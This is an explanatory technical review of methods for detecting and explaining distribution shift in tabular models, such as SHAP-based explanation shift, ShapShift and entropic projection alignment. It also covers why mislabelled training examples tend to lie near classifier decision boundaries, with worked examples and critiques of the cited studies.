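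Loan applications are tabular data. Each row is a case, and each column is a feature with its own meaning, such as age or income. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) proposed comparing the SHAP values of old and new rows. A SHAP value is the share of a prediction attributed to one feature. They call a difference between the two sets an explanation shift.

### Training a detector on the explanations

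The method needs no labels for the new data:

1. Train the model on the old data, but hold some rows back.
2. Compute the SHAP values of the held-back rows and of the new rows. Each row becomes a list with one number per feature.
3. Mark the old lists 0 and the new lists 1, and train a second classifier, the detector, on half of them to tell old from new.
4. Measure the detector's AUROC on the other half.
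5. Inspect the detector's weights to see which features it uses.

The old rows in step 2 must be ones the model did not train on. Otherwise the detector might pick up the difference between training rows and unseen rows, which exists even without a shift.

An AUROC near 0.5 means that the detector can't distinguish the two sets, so the features affect the predictions much as before. An AUROC near 1 means that almost every new row has an explanation unlike the old ones. Mougan and colleagues use logistic regression as the detector, which multiplies each SHAP value by a weight and adds up the results. A positive weight suggests that the feature's share of the prediction is higher in the new data, and a weight near zero suggests that the feature doesn't help explain the shift. But if the SHAP values of two features rise and fall together, the detector can split the weight between them almost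 arbitrarily.

### Two linear models

As in the leaf example, feature $j$ of a linear model with independent features contributes $w_j(x_j - m_j)$, where $w_j$ is its weight and $m_j$ is its mean in the old data. Suppose the old means of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 3 and 5. The table shows one row before and after a change in the data, under two different models.

| Model | Data | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Prediction | Contribution of $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_2$ |
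|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f = 2x_1 + 0x_2$ | Old | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| $f = 2x_1 + 0x_2$ | New | 4 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| $f = x_1 + x_2$ | Old | 4 | 6 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| $f = x_1 + x_2$ | New | 5 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The model $2x_1 + 0x_2$ does not depend on $x_2$. If $x_2$ jumps from 6 to 9, a test on the inputs would detect a shift, but the contributions and the prediction stay the same. In the model $x_1 + x_2$, a rise of 1 in $x_1$ cancels a fall of 1 in $x_2$. A test on the predictions would detect nothing, although both contributions have changed.

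The contributions always add up to the prediction minus the average prediction before the shift, so if the distribution of predictions changes, the explanations must change too. The explanations can also change when the distribution of predictions stays the same.

The means must come from the old data. If every $x_1$ rises by 1 and every $x_2$ falls by 1, the new means are both 4. An analyst who used the new means would get contributions of 1 and 1 for the new row and miss the shift.

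The formula also shows that the detector misses one kind of shift. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ start to rise and fall together, while each keeps its old distribution. Each contribution depends on only one feature, so neither contribution's distribution changes, and a logistic regression on the contributions does not detect the shift. Mougan and colleagues claim that SHAP values do reveal this change in a linear model, but their derivation uses another version of SHAP, which estimates a missing feature from its correlation with the others.

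A high AUROC does not imply a large effect, either. For example, if $f = x_1 + 0.001x_2$ and the range of $x_2$ shifts from $[4, 6]$ to $[9, 11]$, the range of its contribution shifts from $[-0.001, 0.001]$ to $[0.004, 0.006]$. The two contribution ranges don't overlap, so a detector can reach an AUROC of 1, although the predictions have risen by only 0.005 on average. Users of the method should therefore also check how far the average contributions have moved.

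### Tests on artificial data

Mougan and colleagues ran three experiments on artificial data, with 50,000 rows in each sample.

| Model learns | Change in the new data | Inputs differ? | Predictions differ? | Explanations differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \times x_2$ | $x_1$ and $x_2$ become slightly correlated (0.2) | Not when tested one at a time | Yes | Yes |
| $x_1 \times x_2$ | An unrelated feature, $x_3$, rises by 1 | Yes | No | No |
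| $x_1 + x_2$ | $x_1$ moves from 0–1 to 1–2, and $x_2$ from 1–2 to 0–1 | Yes | No | Yes |

When $x_1$ and $x_2$ became correlated, a standard test found no significant change in either feature (p = 0.33 and p = 0.60), but the p-values for their SHAP values were below $10^{-147}$. The detector can detect this shift because the model multiplies the features. If the model has learned the product exactly, SHAP assigns half of it to each feature. A correlation of 0.2 then raises the average product from 0 to 0.2 and each feature's average SHAP value from 0 to 0.1. The average prediction also rises, so this experiment shows an advantage over testing inputs one at a time but not over testing predictions.

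In a further experiment, the model learned $x_1 \times x_2 + x_3$ and only the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ changed. A detector trained on explanations was more sensitive than one trained on predictions, probably because $x_3$ adds unrelated variation to every prediction. Explanations list each feature's contribution separately, so the detector could give $x_3$ little weight, and its weight for $x_3$ was close to zero. The method therefore correctly identified the features involved in the shift, which were known in this experiment.

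### From California to Puerto Rico

Mougan and colleagues ran a test on real data from the US Census. They trained models on 2014 records from California and applied them to 2018 records from every state and Puerto Rico. To find the features behind a shift, they trained the detector on 1,000 random samples from California in 2014 and 1,000 from each of the other places, and compared the two sets of weights.

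| Task | Place with the largest explanation shift | Features behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the commute longer than 20 minutes? | Puerto Rico | Citizenship |
| Is the person employed? | Puerto Rico | Citizenship, military service |
| Is the person's income above $50,000? | Kansas | Place of birth, race, working hours |
| Did the person live at the same address a year ago? | Puerto Rico | Citizenship |

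For commuting and income, the smallest shift was in California itself, where only the year had changed. For employment, the AUROC stayed below 0.60 everywhere except Puerto Rico. The states ranked differently across tasks, as expected, because the method measures a shift's effect on a particular model.

The Census code for citizenship has a separate value for people born in Puerto Rico and other US territories. Most people in Puerto Rico have this value, which is rare in California. The shift found for citizenship may therefore reflect how the Census records birthplace more than any difference in legal status.

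Mougan and colleagues also report that explanations were more sensitive to the shift than predictions on these data. The added sensitivity is useful only if the extra alarms are justified, and nobody knows how large the shift in Kansas should be. But the Census records contain the true answers for every state, so one could check whether the model lost the most accuracy in the states with the highest AUROC.

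### Why new labels are still necessary

The formula for a contribution contains the model's weight, the feature's value and its old mean, but not the correct label. If the relation between inputs and labels changes while the inputs stay the same, every SHAP value stays the same. Suppose a shop predicts which customers will buy luggage, and a pandemic stops them from travelling. Most of the predicted sales never happen, but the customers' ages, incomes and past purchases are the same as the month before. The model therefore makes the same predictions with the same explanations, so the detector's AUROC is 0.5.

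Mougan Navarro (2025), the method's lead developer, later worked out a numerical version of this problem in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, where two features swap weights in the correct formula. Suppose the label changes from $3x_1 + x_2$ to $x_1 + 3x_2$. For a row in which $x_1$ is 1 above its mean, the old model gives $x_1$ a contribution of 3 both before and after the change, while a model trained on the new labels would give it 1. Comparing the two models would reveal the change, but training the new one requires the missing labels.

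The detector can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. In the artificial example with $x_1 + x_2$, the two features swap ranges, so the old and new contributions don't overlap and the AUROC can reach 1. Yet the correct answer is still $x_1 + x_2$, and the model is as accurate as before.

Accuracy can therefore collapse when the detector's AUROC is 0.5 and stay the same when it is 1. Mougan and colleagues accept that their method cannot predict a loss of accuracy. A modest random sample of new labels can measure that loss directly. With 400 labels, an estimated accuracy of about 90% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The detector is more useful for deciding when to collect such a sample and which features to examine while waiting for the labels.

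### Two methods that explain other quantities

Researchers at J.P. Morgan have developed two methods. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) splits a change in the average prediction into contributions from changes in subgroups of the data. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) reweights old data to resemble the new data, mainly to estimate how many errors the model now makes.

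| Method | Quantity explained | Labels used after training | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation shift | Difference between old and new SHAP values | None | SHAP values reflect how the model uses its features |
| ShapShift | Change in the average prediction | None | A small decision tree captures the subgroups that matter |
| Entropic projection alignment | The model's error on new data, and the features behind the shift | Old labels | One model could do well on both old and new data; to name features, only a few may have driven the shift |

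### ShapShift: which subgroups changed the average?

ShapShift takes its subgroups from a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions and makes one prediction for each final group, or leaf. Suppose a tree gives unemployed applicants a 10% chance of approval, employed applicants who earn less than $50,000 a 50% chance, and other employed applicants a 90% chance. (The figures are invented.)

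| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants who are employed | 60% | 80% |
| Share of employed applicants who earn $50,000 or more | 50% | 75% |
| Average chance of approval | 46% | 66% |

ShapShift splits the 20-point rise between the two proportions by changing them one at a time. Changing only the employment rate raises the average to 58%, and changing only the share of high earners raises it to 52%. The employment rate therefore adds 12 points if it changes first and 14 if it changes second, so its Shapley value is the mean of the two, 13. The share of high earners adds 6 points if it changes first and 8 if it changes second, so its Shapley value is 7.

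The two proportions in this calculation can change independently, unlike the leaf sizes, which must add up to 100%. The share of all applicants who are employed and earn at least $50,000 rises from 30% to 60%. If the other two groups stayed at 40% and 30%, the total would be 130%, so someone would have to decide how to shrink them. Bewley and colleagues show that one such choice gives a nonzero value to a group whose size has not changed.

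A single tree can't fully describe a random forest or a neural network, because the model's average prediction within a leaf may also change. ShapShift reports the effect of those changes as "unexplained". For a forest, it repeats the analysis on every tree and keeps the tree with the smallest unexplained part. For a neural network, it grows a new tree, choosing questions that keep this part small.

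Bewley and colleagues tested the method on 250 shifts between states and years in the US Census data. With only eight leaves per tree, the unexplained part averaged less than 6% of the change for every type of model. This is encouraging, but the researchers trained each model on both the old and the new data. A bank's model has been trained only on the old data when a shift occurs, and it may behave less predictably on unfamiliar cases.

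A small unexplained part also doesn't prove that the explanation is right. Changes within different leaves can cancel out, as $x_1$ and $x_2$ did in the linear example, and choosing the best of 100 trees makes this more likely. Several trees might also leave almost nothing unexplained but split the data differently, and so attribute the shift to different subgroups. Anyone using the method on a forest should compare the best few trees before acting on the top one.

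One example concerns a forest that classifies breast tumours. Its predicted rate of malignancy was 25 percentage points lower for cases reported after January 1989 than for cases from that month. The chosen tree explained all but 0.4% of this fall, mostly by a rise in cases with a low score for one feature of the cell nuclei. Bewley and colleagues point out that either the tumours or the testing might have changed, and that their method cannot show which.

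### Entropic projection alignment: estimating errors without new labels

Amoukou and colleagues try to estimate the number that the bank most wants to know, the model's error on the new data. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the values of each feature, and the model's predictions, into ten bins.
2. Give every old row a weight so that the weighted share of old rows in each bin matches the share of new rows. Among all the sets of weights that do this, choose the most even one.
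3. Average the model's errors on the old rows, using these weights.

The most even weights have the form

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\xi \cdot \Phi(x_i))}{\sum_k \exp(\xi \cdot \Phi(x_k))}.$$

Here $\Phi(x_i)$ records which bins row $i$ falls into, and $\xi$ holds one number per bin. A program adjusts these numbers until the shares match. Evenly spread weights make the estimate more stable, because no small group of rows can dominate it.

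Suppose the old data contain 80 younger and 20 older applicants, and the model misclassifies 10% of the younger applicants and 30% of the older ones. Its overall error is 14%. If the new applicants are half younger and half older, each older applicant in the old data gets four times the weight of a younger one, and the estimated error rises to 20%.

That estimate is right only if the error rates within the two age groups have stayed the same. More generally, Amoukou and colleagues prove that

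$$|\text{true new error} - \text{estimated error}| \le D + C.$$

The term $D$ measures how much the disagreement between two models can change from the reweighted old data to the new data. Good bins keep it small. Matching averages alone is not enough, because values of −1 and 1 have the same average as values of −2 and 2, but a cutoff at 1.5 treats them differently. The term $C$ is the lowest combined error a single model could achieve on both datasets. If the relation between inputs and labels has changed, $C$ may be large, and no choice of bins or weights will reduce it to zero. This method would also fail on the shop's luggage model.

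In most tests, the method's estimates were more accurate than those of its rivals. For one group of shifts in the Census data, the true error was 0.24 to 0.34 higher on the new data than on the old. The method's estimates were off by 0.055 on average, compared with 0.16 to 0.19 for the three rivals that could handle datasets of this size. It also recognised 97.8% of the shifts in these data as harmful, but all of them were harmful, so a method that always raised an alarm would have scored 100%. In a more informative test that included harmless shifts, the method caught 76.5% of the harmful shifts and raised a false alarm for 5.6% of the harmless ones.

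To identify the features behind a shift, the method matches only a few features at a time and looks for the smallest set that makes the old data resemble the new. For example, if matching age alone also brings incomes and working hours into line, the method attributes the shift to age. The method also assumes that the other features keep their old relation to the chosen ones (and, in one version, to the label). Amoukou and colleagues made this true in their tests by splitting the data on a single feature. Even then, in one group of shifts, the method identified the right feature only 71% of the time, compared with 60% for the next-best method. Real shifts seldom come from a clean split, so accuracy on a bank's data could well be lower.

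The weights can also help correct the model, but new labels helped much more. In the most harmful shifts in which both features and labels changed, further training on old data improved the model by 4.2% without the weights and 6.2% with them. Training on labelled new data improved it by 49.7%.

### Different causes of the same shift

All these methods compare two tables of data, but different changes can produce the same two tables. Suppose half of a bank's old applicants are 30 and half are 40, while half of the new ones are 40 and half are 50. A software fault may have added ten years to every age, or the 30-year-olds may have gone to another bank and 50-year-olds taken their place. Amoukou and colleagues point out that infinitely many transformations lead from the old data to the new, so they need to assume that only a few features drive the shift.

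One ShapShift experiment compared two datasets that the researchers had built from arbitrary mixtures of states. A tree's average prediction that a person has public health insurance rose by 6 points between the datasets. ShapShift attributed 4.2 of those points to a fall in the share of disabled people who lived in Alaska, from 78% to 29%. The calculation may be correct, but it would be misleading to conclude that disabled people had moved away from Alaska, because the fall came from how the researchers mixed the states.

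Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, discuss a company that predicts which customers will leave. Its data come from activity logs, which pass through several programs before they reach the model. Suppose the recorded average falls from 20 logins a month to 15. In the old data, half of the customers were younger people with 30 logins each, and the rest were older people with 10. (These figures are invented.)

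| Cause | Logins per younger customer | Logins per older customer | Share of younger customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program loses a quarter of the log entries | 22.5 | 7.5 | 50% |
| Customers log in a quarter less often | 22.5 | 7.5 | 50% |
| Many younger customers have left | 30 | 10 | 25% |

Comparing customers of the same age reveals the loss of younger customers, because logins within each age group have not changed. But if the program loses entries evenly, the fault produces the same data as the change in behaviour, and therefore the same predictions, SHAP values and estimated errors. No method in this section can then distinguish the two causes.

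The company needs to distinguish the two causes because they call for different responses. If the program is losing entries, the model will wrongly predict that loyal customers are about to leave, and the company should repair the program. If customers really have lost interest, the same predictions may be right. Retraining the model on the faulty data would make its predictions worse once the company repaired the program.

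Leest and colleagues propose to record the state of each program, such as its rate of parsing errors, and outside events, such as a service outage, as well as the model's inputs, and to include them all in a map of causes. When an alert comes, the company first finds the part of the system where the shift began, then looks for a fault there, and considers outside causes only if it finds none. In the example, a rise in parsing errors would suggest that the program was at fault. The answer can also be "cannot determine", since something unrecorded may have caused the shift. Leest and colleagues illustrate the approach with scenarios but have not yet tested it, and its answers would depend on whether the company had drawn the map correctly.

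## Handwritten digits: why wrongly labelled examples lie near the boundary

Collecting labels helps only if they are right. Even MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, contains some wrong labels. In *Interpreting Shared Deep Learning Models via Explicable Boundary Trees*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2017) found a few of them while examining a network's decision boundary.

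They wanted to show users how a network tells the digits apart without publishing all its training data. Their method builds a tree from images near the boundary:

1. Run the network on every training image and record its ten output probabilities, one for each digit.
2. Sort the images by their distance from the boundary of their class, measured in these probabilities, and start the tree with the closest one.
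3. Take another image, preferably one that is similar to the last but belongs to a different class.
4. Add it to the tree if the closest image already there belongs to a different class. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no images are left.

The finished tree had only 102 images. Giving each new digit the label of the closest image in the tree reproduced the network's labels with 99.72% fidelity.

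Every link in the tree joins two images from different classes, so the links between 3s and 5s show that part of the boundary. Here Wu and colleagues noticed some labels that made no sense. Two images looked like 9s, but one was on the 3 side and the other on the 5 side. They later confirmed that these images were mislabelled, citing a blog post about errors in MNIST. Their explanation is that a mislabelled digit still resembles the digits of its real class, so it turns up near the boundary.

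The tree is weak evidence that wrongly labelled images generally lie near the boundary, because it selects images that are near the boundary. It would contain some wrong labels even if most of MNIST's wrong labels lay elsewhere, and Wu and colleagues do not report how many they found or missed. They also measured distance in output probabilities, not in pixels, and an image can be close to the boundary by one measure but not the other.

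### Close to which boundary?

A neatly written 3 labelled 5 is far from the expert boundary, because no competent person would hesitate to read it as a 3. But it can be close to the learned boundary if the network has learned to classify this one image as a 5. A scrawl halfway between a 3 and a 5 is close to the expert boundary whatever its label.

There are three reasons why a wrongly labelled example might lie near one boundary or the other.

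| Cause | Boundary the example is near | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| People make more mistakes on ambiguous examples | Expert | The chance of an error depends on the example |
| The model learns the wrong label | Learned | The model also labels a similar example correctly |
| The model rejects the wrong label | Learned, perhaps | The example resembles others that the model misclassifies |

### Mistakes on ambiguous images

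People disagree about where one class ends and another begins. In *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models* (2017), ten people marked the point of change in series of generated images that gradually turned from one class into another. They agreed more when the images were clear and the change was sudden. On series between shoes and bags, their marks varied by around nine images. Anyone labelling a single image from within that range could easily choose the "wrong" class.

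To find out whether real labelling errors gather on such images, researchers can ask several people to label each image. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Three paid workers labelled each photograph independently, and 17.7% of the individual labels were wrong.

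If every label had the same 17.7% chance of being wrong, and wrong labels were spread evenly over the other nine classes, the three workers would rarely make the same mistake. The first column below gives the results expected under these assumptions. The second gives the published results, except for its last row, which is calculated from them.

| | Expected from even, independent errors | Actual |
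|---|---|---|
| At least one of the three labels is wrong | 44.2% | 40.2% |
| The majority vote is wrong | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| All three workers choose the same wrong label | 0.007% | 0.48% |

The last row amounts to about 240 photographs instead of 3 or 4. Errors therefore cluster on particular photographs, or at least on particular classes. For example, workers confused trucks with cars far more often than they confused most other pairs, which would explain some of the clustering even if all trucks were equally hard to recognise. But Wei and colleagues tested whether class alone could explain the errors, and concluded that the errors also depend on the individual image.

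*Human-annotated label noise and their impact on ConvNets* (2023) reached the same conclusion for aerial and satellite scenes. People made fewer mistakes on aeroplanes than on any other category except beaches. In every category except beaches, they made unusually many mistakes on a few pictures.

Some of these disagreements may have no right answer. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators chose another label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Annotators were asked whether a given label applied to the image, which is a somewhat leading question. But some classes also overlap, such as "laptop computer" and "notebook computer", and no expert could draw a boundary between those two. *Is one annotation enough?* (2022) argues that a majority vote hides such ambiguity, and shows images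 for which even the majority disagrees with the official label.

Ambiguity does not explain every error, though. Wei and colleagues report that workers labelling CIFAR-10 often swapped similar classes, but also confused the remaining classes at a low, fairly even rate. These evenly spread errors look like carelessness, which can affect even a clear image. In a version with 100 classes, 40.2% of the labels were wrong, and nearly two thirds of those (25.6% of all labels) placed the image in the wrong broad group. Some of these errors may still come from ambiguity, because things in different groups can look alike.

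Most ambiguous images can be labelled correctly even if most wrong labels are on them. As an invented example, suppose 100 images in 1,000 are ambiguous, and people mislabel 25% of those and 1% of the other 900. The ambiguous images then have 25 of the 34 wrong labels, but 75 of the 100 ambiguous images are labelled correctly.

The labelling studies support the first cause well, but only for the expert boundary, because they did not measure how far the images were from a classifier's boundary. A classifier that has learned the classes well should have its boundary in roughly the same place as the expert boundary.

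### Learning a wrong label

A network fits a training example's label if it returns that label for the example. Large networks can fit nearly every label in their training data, including wrong ones. To fit a wrong label, a network has to assign the wrong class to a region among examples of the right class.

Let $x$ be a 3 with the wrong label 5, and let $x'$ be a similar 3 with the right label. Suppose the network fits both. Let $s$ be its score for 5 minus its highest score for any other digit, so that $s(x) > 0$ and $s(x') < 0$. Now follow the straight edit path from $x$ (at $t=0$) to $x'$ (at $t=1$). The score changes continuously along this path, from positive to negative, so it must be zero at some point $t^*$. That point is on the learned boundary, and its distance from $x$ is $t^*\lVert x - x'\rVert$. The margin $m(x)$ cannot be larger than that, so

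$$m(x) \le t^*\lVert x - x'\rVert \le \lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

The margin of the mislabelled image is therefore at most its distance from the correctly labelled neighbour.

The same boundary point also limits the neighbour's margin, because it lies at a distance of $(1-t^*)\lVert x - x'\rVert$ from $x'$. Adding the two limits gives

$$m(x) + m(x') \le \lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

The margins of the two images can add up to no more than the distance between them, so a wrong label can also reduce the margins of correctly labelled images nearby.

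The proof works for any two fitted examples with different labels, but a wrong label usually shortens the distance to the nearest differently labelled example. Suppose a 3 is 4 units from the nearest other 3 and 7 units from the nearest image of any other digit. Its margin can be at most 7 if it is labelled correctly, but at most 4 if it is labelled 5.

These are only upper limits. Adversarial examples show that ordinary images often have very small margins, and if every image had a margin of 1, limits of 4 and 7 would not distinguish right labels from wrong ones. The proof also doesn't establish the shape of the wrong region. With two features, the region might be completely surrounded by 3s, but neighbours can't block every direction in the 784-pixel space of MNIST digits, so there it might be a thin strip connected to the other 5s.

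### Margins of images with random labels

Whether wrongly labelled images have smaller margins in practice therefore has to be measured. In *The Missing Margin*, Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023) gave random wrong labels to 20% of the training images in MNIST and 10% of those in CIFAR-10. They then trained networks of various sizes until almost all the networks fitted nearly every label. Like Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, they searched for the closest point to each image where two classes receive equal outputs. They did this for 10,000 training images per network, about 8.9 million searches per dataset, and kept only images whose labels the network had fitted.

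The relabelled images had significantly smaller margins on average than the correctly labelled images in the same networks, for both datasets and every network size. The labels were changed at random, so ambiguity cannot explain the difference, and the experiment isolates the second cause. Theunissen and colleagues also suggest that relabelled images have small margins because they are so close to correctly labelled ones, as the neighbour bound implies.

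The correctly labelled images also had smaller margins than in networks trained without wrong labels, as one would expect if the distance between neighbours limits both their margins. For MNIST, longer training could also explain the difference, since it can itself reduce margins. The networks with wrong labels needed 1,000 passes through the training data, while the others had 100. The CIFAR-10 networks all had 500 passes, so that comparison is fairer.

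A small margin is not a reliable sign of a wrong label, however. In another version of the experiment, Theunissen and colleagues kept the labels but replaced some images with random noise. The noise images also had small margins, which on CIFAR-10 were about as small as those of the relabelled images. The neighbour bound cannot explain this, because noise images have no close neighbours. Theunissen and colleagues suggest that training does little to move the boundary away from such isolated images. Unlike wrong labels, the noise images had little effect on the margins of the other images.

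### Wrong labels that the model rejects

A network may also still classify a mislabelled 3 as a 3. The neighbour bound then does not apply, because the image and its neighbour have the same predicted label, so the line between them need not cross the boundary. But the image counts as misclassified because the prediction differs from its recorded label, and misclassified images tend to have small margins.

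Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, compared the margins of correctly and incorrectly classified images. They estimated margins with an attack called DeepFool:

1. Treat the network as linear near the image, and calculate where its boundary would then be.
2. Move the image to that point.
3. Check the network's label. If it has not changed, repeat from the new position.

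The total distance moved is an estimate of the margin and, as with any flip point, only an upper limit.

In their main experiment, Mickisch and colleagues trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and estimated margins for 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images. The misclassified images were significantly closer to the boundary on average, and their margins varied less. The same pattern appeared in MNIST and in networks trained to resist attacks. The networks usually gave high confidence scores to misclassified images too, so the difference was much clearer in the margins than in the scores. The study is marked as work in progress, with results for CIFAR-10 to follow in a later version.

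Mickisch and colleagues suggest that training causes the difference. Training penalises wrong predictions, so it pushes the boundary towards misclassified images to correct them. In support, they show that most images misclassified after one pass through the data had also been misclassified after the previous pass. But the difference also appears in the test images, and errors on those images do not affect training.

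A simpler explanation, which covers both groups, is that misclassified examples have small margins because a good classifier makes most of its errors close to its boundary. Suppose a learned boundary between two species of leaf runs parallel to the correct one, 1 cm away. Every misclassified leaf lies in the strip between the two boundaries, so its margin is at most 1 cm, while correctly classified leaves can be any distance from the learned boundary.

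This explanation doesn't apply to a neat 3 wrongly labelled 5. When the network classifies the image as a 3, it is correct, so the image is not in the strip between the two boundaries and may be far from both. The explanation based on training would still apply, because the penalty depends on the recorded label. If the penalty's effect is strong enough, the network ends up fitting the wrong label, and the neighbour bound then applies. If training stops early, the image may still be well inside the region of 3s.

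The third cause therefore has the weakest evidence. Mickisch and colleagues added no wrong labels, and Theunissen and colleagues left out images whose labels the network had not fitted. One could test this cause directly by changing some labels at random, stopping training before the network fits them, and comparing the margins of those images with those of correctly labelled ones.

### Errors far from the class boundary

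Random label changes don't depend on an example's content, so they can affect any example. If most examples are clear, most of the wrong labels will be on clear examples. In *MARGIN*, Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2017) tested a method for finding wrong labels on 4,138 Enron emails labelled "spam" or "not spam", after changing 10% of the labels at random. (The name is an acronym, and the method does not measure margins.)

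Their method links each email to the 20 emails most like it in vocabulary. It gives each email $i$ a distrust value $f(i)$, the share of its neighbours that have a different label. Its final score is high when an email's distrust differs sharply from that of its neighbours. With a simple average over the neighbours, the score is

$$I(i) = \bigl(f(i) - \text{average } f \text{ of the neighbours of } i\bigr)^2.$$

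If the label of a clear spam email is changed to "not spam" and its 20 neighbours are all labelled "spam", its distrust is 1. Each neighbour's label differs from that of only one of its own 20 neighbours, so each neighbour's distrust is 0.05. The email's score is $(1 - 0.05)^2$, or about 0.90. An email on the boundary, with ten neighbours of each class, has a distrust of 0.5 with either label, and its neighbours also have values of about 0.5. Its score is close to 0, so the method is little help in judging whether its label is wrong.

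This matches the published result. Among the emails with changed labels, the highest scores were for those far from the class boundary, where nearly all the neighbours had the email's original label. Someone who checked the 30% of emails with the highest scores could find nearly 95% of the changed labels.

This result and the idea that wrong labels lie near the boundary can both be true of the same email, although they seem to conflict. Anirudh and colleagues judged distance by the labels of similar emails, not by the boundary of a trained classifier. An email surrounded by 20 close neighbours of the other class is far from the expert boundary. But a classifier that fits the email's wrong label has to place a boundary between the email and those neighbours, so the email has a small margin.

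The experiment also can't show where people make mistakes, because the researchers chose the errors at random. If the wrong labels had been on ambiguous emails, many would have received low scores, and the method would probably have found fewer of them.

### Random and realistic label noise

Researchers who study wrong labels often create them artificially. Their methods differ in which examples get a wrong label and which wrong label each one gets.

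| Type of label noise | Examples affected | Wrong label chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | All equally likely | Any other class, all equally likely |
| Asymmetric | All equally likely | A fixed class, such as the next one in the list |
| Confidence-based | All equally likely | The wrong class that a trained classifier finds most probable |
| Margin-dependent | Mostly those near the boundary | Depends on the recipe |
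| Human errors on CIFAR-10 | Some images more than others | Mostly similar classes |

Marks, Griffin and Corso (2024), in *Class-wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty and Detect Label Mistakes*, compared symmetric, asymmetric, confidence-based and human labelling errors. The human errors were cases where a single annotator had disagreed with a label that several people had agreed on and checked. When they tested methods for finding wrong labels, human errors gave almost exactly the same results as confidence-based ones.

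Marks and colleagues' recipe for confidence-based noise gives every example the same chance of a wrong label. A neat 3 is as likely to be relabelled as a scrawled one, and the classifier only determines which wrong digit it becomes. The recipe therefore doesn't support their claim that this noise turns examples near class boundaries into mistakes. Their result is evidence that people tend to choose a plausible wrong class. The evidence that people make more mistakes on ambiguous examples comes from the repeated labelling of the same images.

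The type of label noise affects how well a method finds wrong labels. Marks and colleagues' method outperformed other methods on hard datasets with symmetric and asymmetric errors, but they describe it as especially vulnerable to confidence-based errors. A method that finds random errors well may therefore do worse on the mistakes that people make.

### How wrong labels change the odds

Wrong labels affect the boundary as well as the individual examples near it. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) derived this effect for two classes when the same share of each is mislabelled.

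Suppose a certain shape of digit is a 3 with probability $p$ and otherwise a 5. The odds of a 3 are $k = p/(1-p)$. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong in both directions, the label "3" appears on correctly labelled 3s and wrongly labelled 5s, so its probability is

$$p^* = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p).$$

The label "5" has probability $(1-e)(1-p) + e\,p$. Dividing the first by the second, and then dividing top and bottom by $(1-e)(1-p)$, gives the odds in the noisy labels:

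$$k^* = \frac{k + r}{rk + 1}, \qquad r = \frac{e}{1-e}.$$

With 10% errors, $r$ is 1/9, which gives these values:

| True odds of a 3 | Odds in the noisy labels |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.85 |
| 9 | 4.56 |
| 99 | 8.26 |

All the odds move towards 1, and they cannot exceed 9 even for a shape that is certainly a 3. But odds of 1 don't change, so the best boundary stays where it was if both kinds of error are equally bad.

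If one kind of error is worse than the other, a program that ignores the label noise can make serious mistakes. Suppose missing a leaf of species A is nine times as bad as a false A. The best rule then predicts A whenever the odds of A are at least 1/9. But with 10% of the labels wrong, the noisy odds of A are at least 1/9 even for a leaf that is certainly a B, so the program would label every leaf A. To get the intended boundary, it would have to raise the threshold to about 0.22, which the formula gives for true odds of 1/9.

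Even when the boundary stays in the same place, it becomes harder to find. The formula for $p^*$ can be written as

$$p^* - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

When 10% of labels are wrong, the difference from an even split shrinks to 80% of its true size. A shape that is a 3 in 55% of cases is labelled "3" in only 54%. The number of labels needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so telling which side of the boundary the shape is on takes about 1.56 times as many labels. Hand recommends simpler models in such conditions, because noisy labels make the finer details of a complicated boundary very inaccurate.

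The last formula also holds if the error rate varies between shapes, as long as it is the same for both classes at each shape. The boundary still doesn't move if the rate stays below 50% everywhere. But if people mislabel 30% of the shapes close to the boundary, about 6.25 times as many labels are needed there. Errors on ambiguous examples therefore make the boundary harder to find than the same number of errors spread at random.

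Human errors are often more common in one direction than the other, though. The workers in the CIFAR-10 study were more likely to label a photograph "automobile" than "truck", and "horse" than "deer". Suppose they label 10% of trucks "automobile" but never label an automobile "truck". Then "truck" becomes the more common label only when a photograph has at least a 56% chance of showing a truck. The noisy labels move the boundary into the trucks' side, and collecting more labels of the same kind would not move it back.

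The formulas describe the best classifier for a large number of noisy labels. A network that fits every wrong label individually doesn't average the errors out. In the experiments by Theunissen and colleagues, wrong labels noticeably increased the error on new images, while replacing the same number of training images with noise did not.

### When a few examples move the boundary

Even without wrong labels, a learned boundary can depend heavily on the details of the training data. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed this in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), using artificial data that a network could classify by either of two features. Along the first feature, the two classes lay at a distance of $\varepsilon$ on either side of zero. Along the second, they alternated in bands 10 units apart.

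When $\varepsilon$ was below 0.2, the network separated the bands and hardly used the first feature. When $\varepsilon$ was above 0.5, it did not use the bands and drew a boundary across the first feature. Moving the training points by a few tenths of a unit had produced an entirely different boundary. The networks classified all the test data correctly in both cases, so the change could not be detected from their accuracy.

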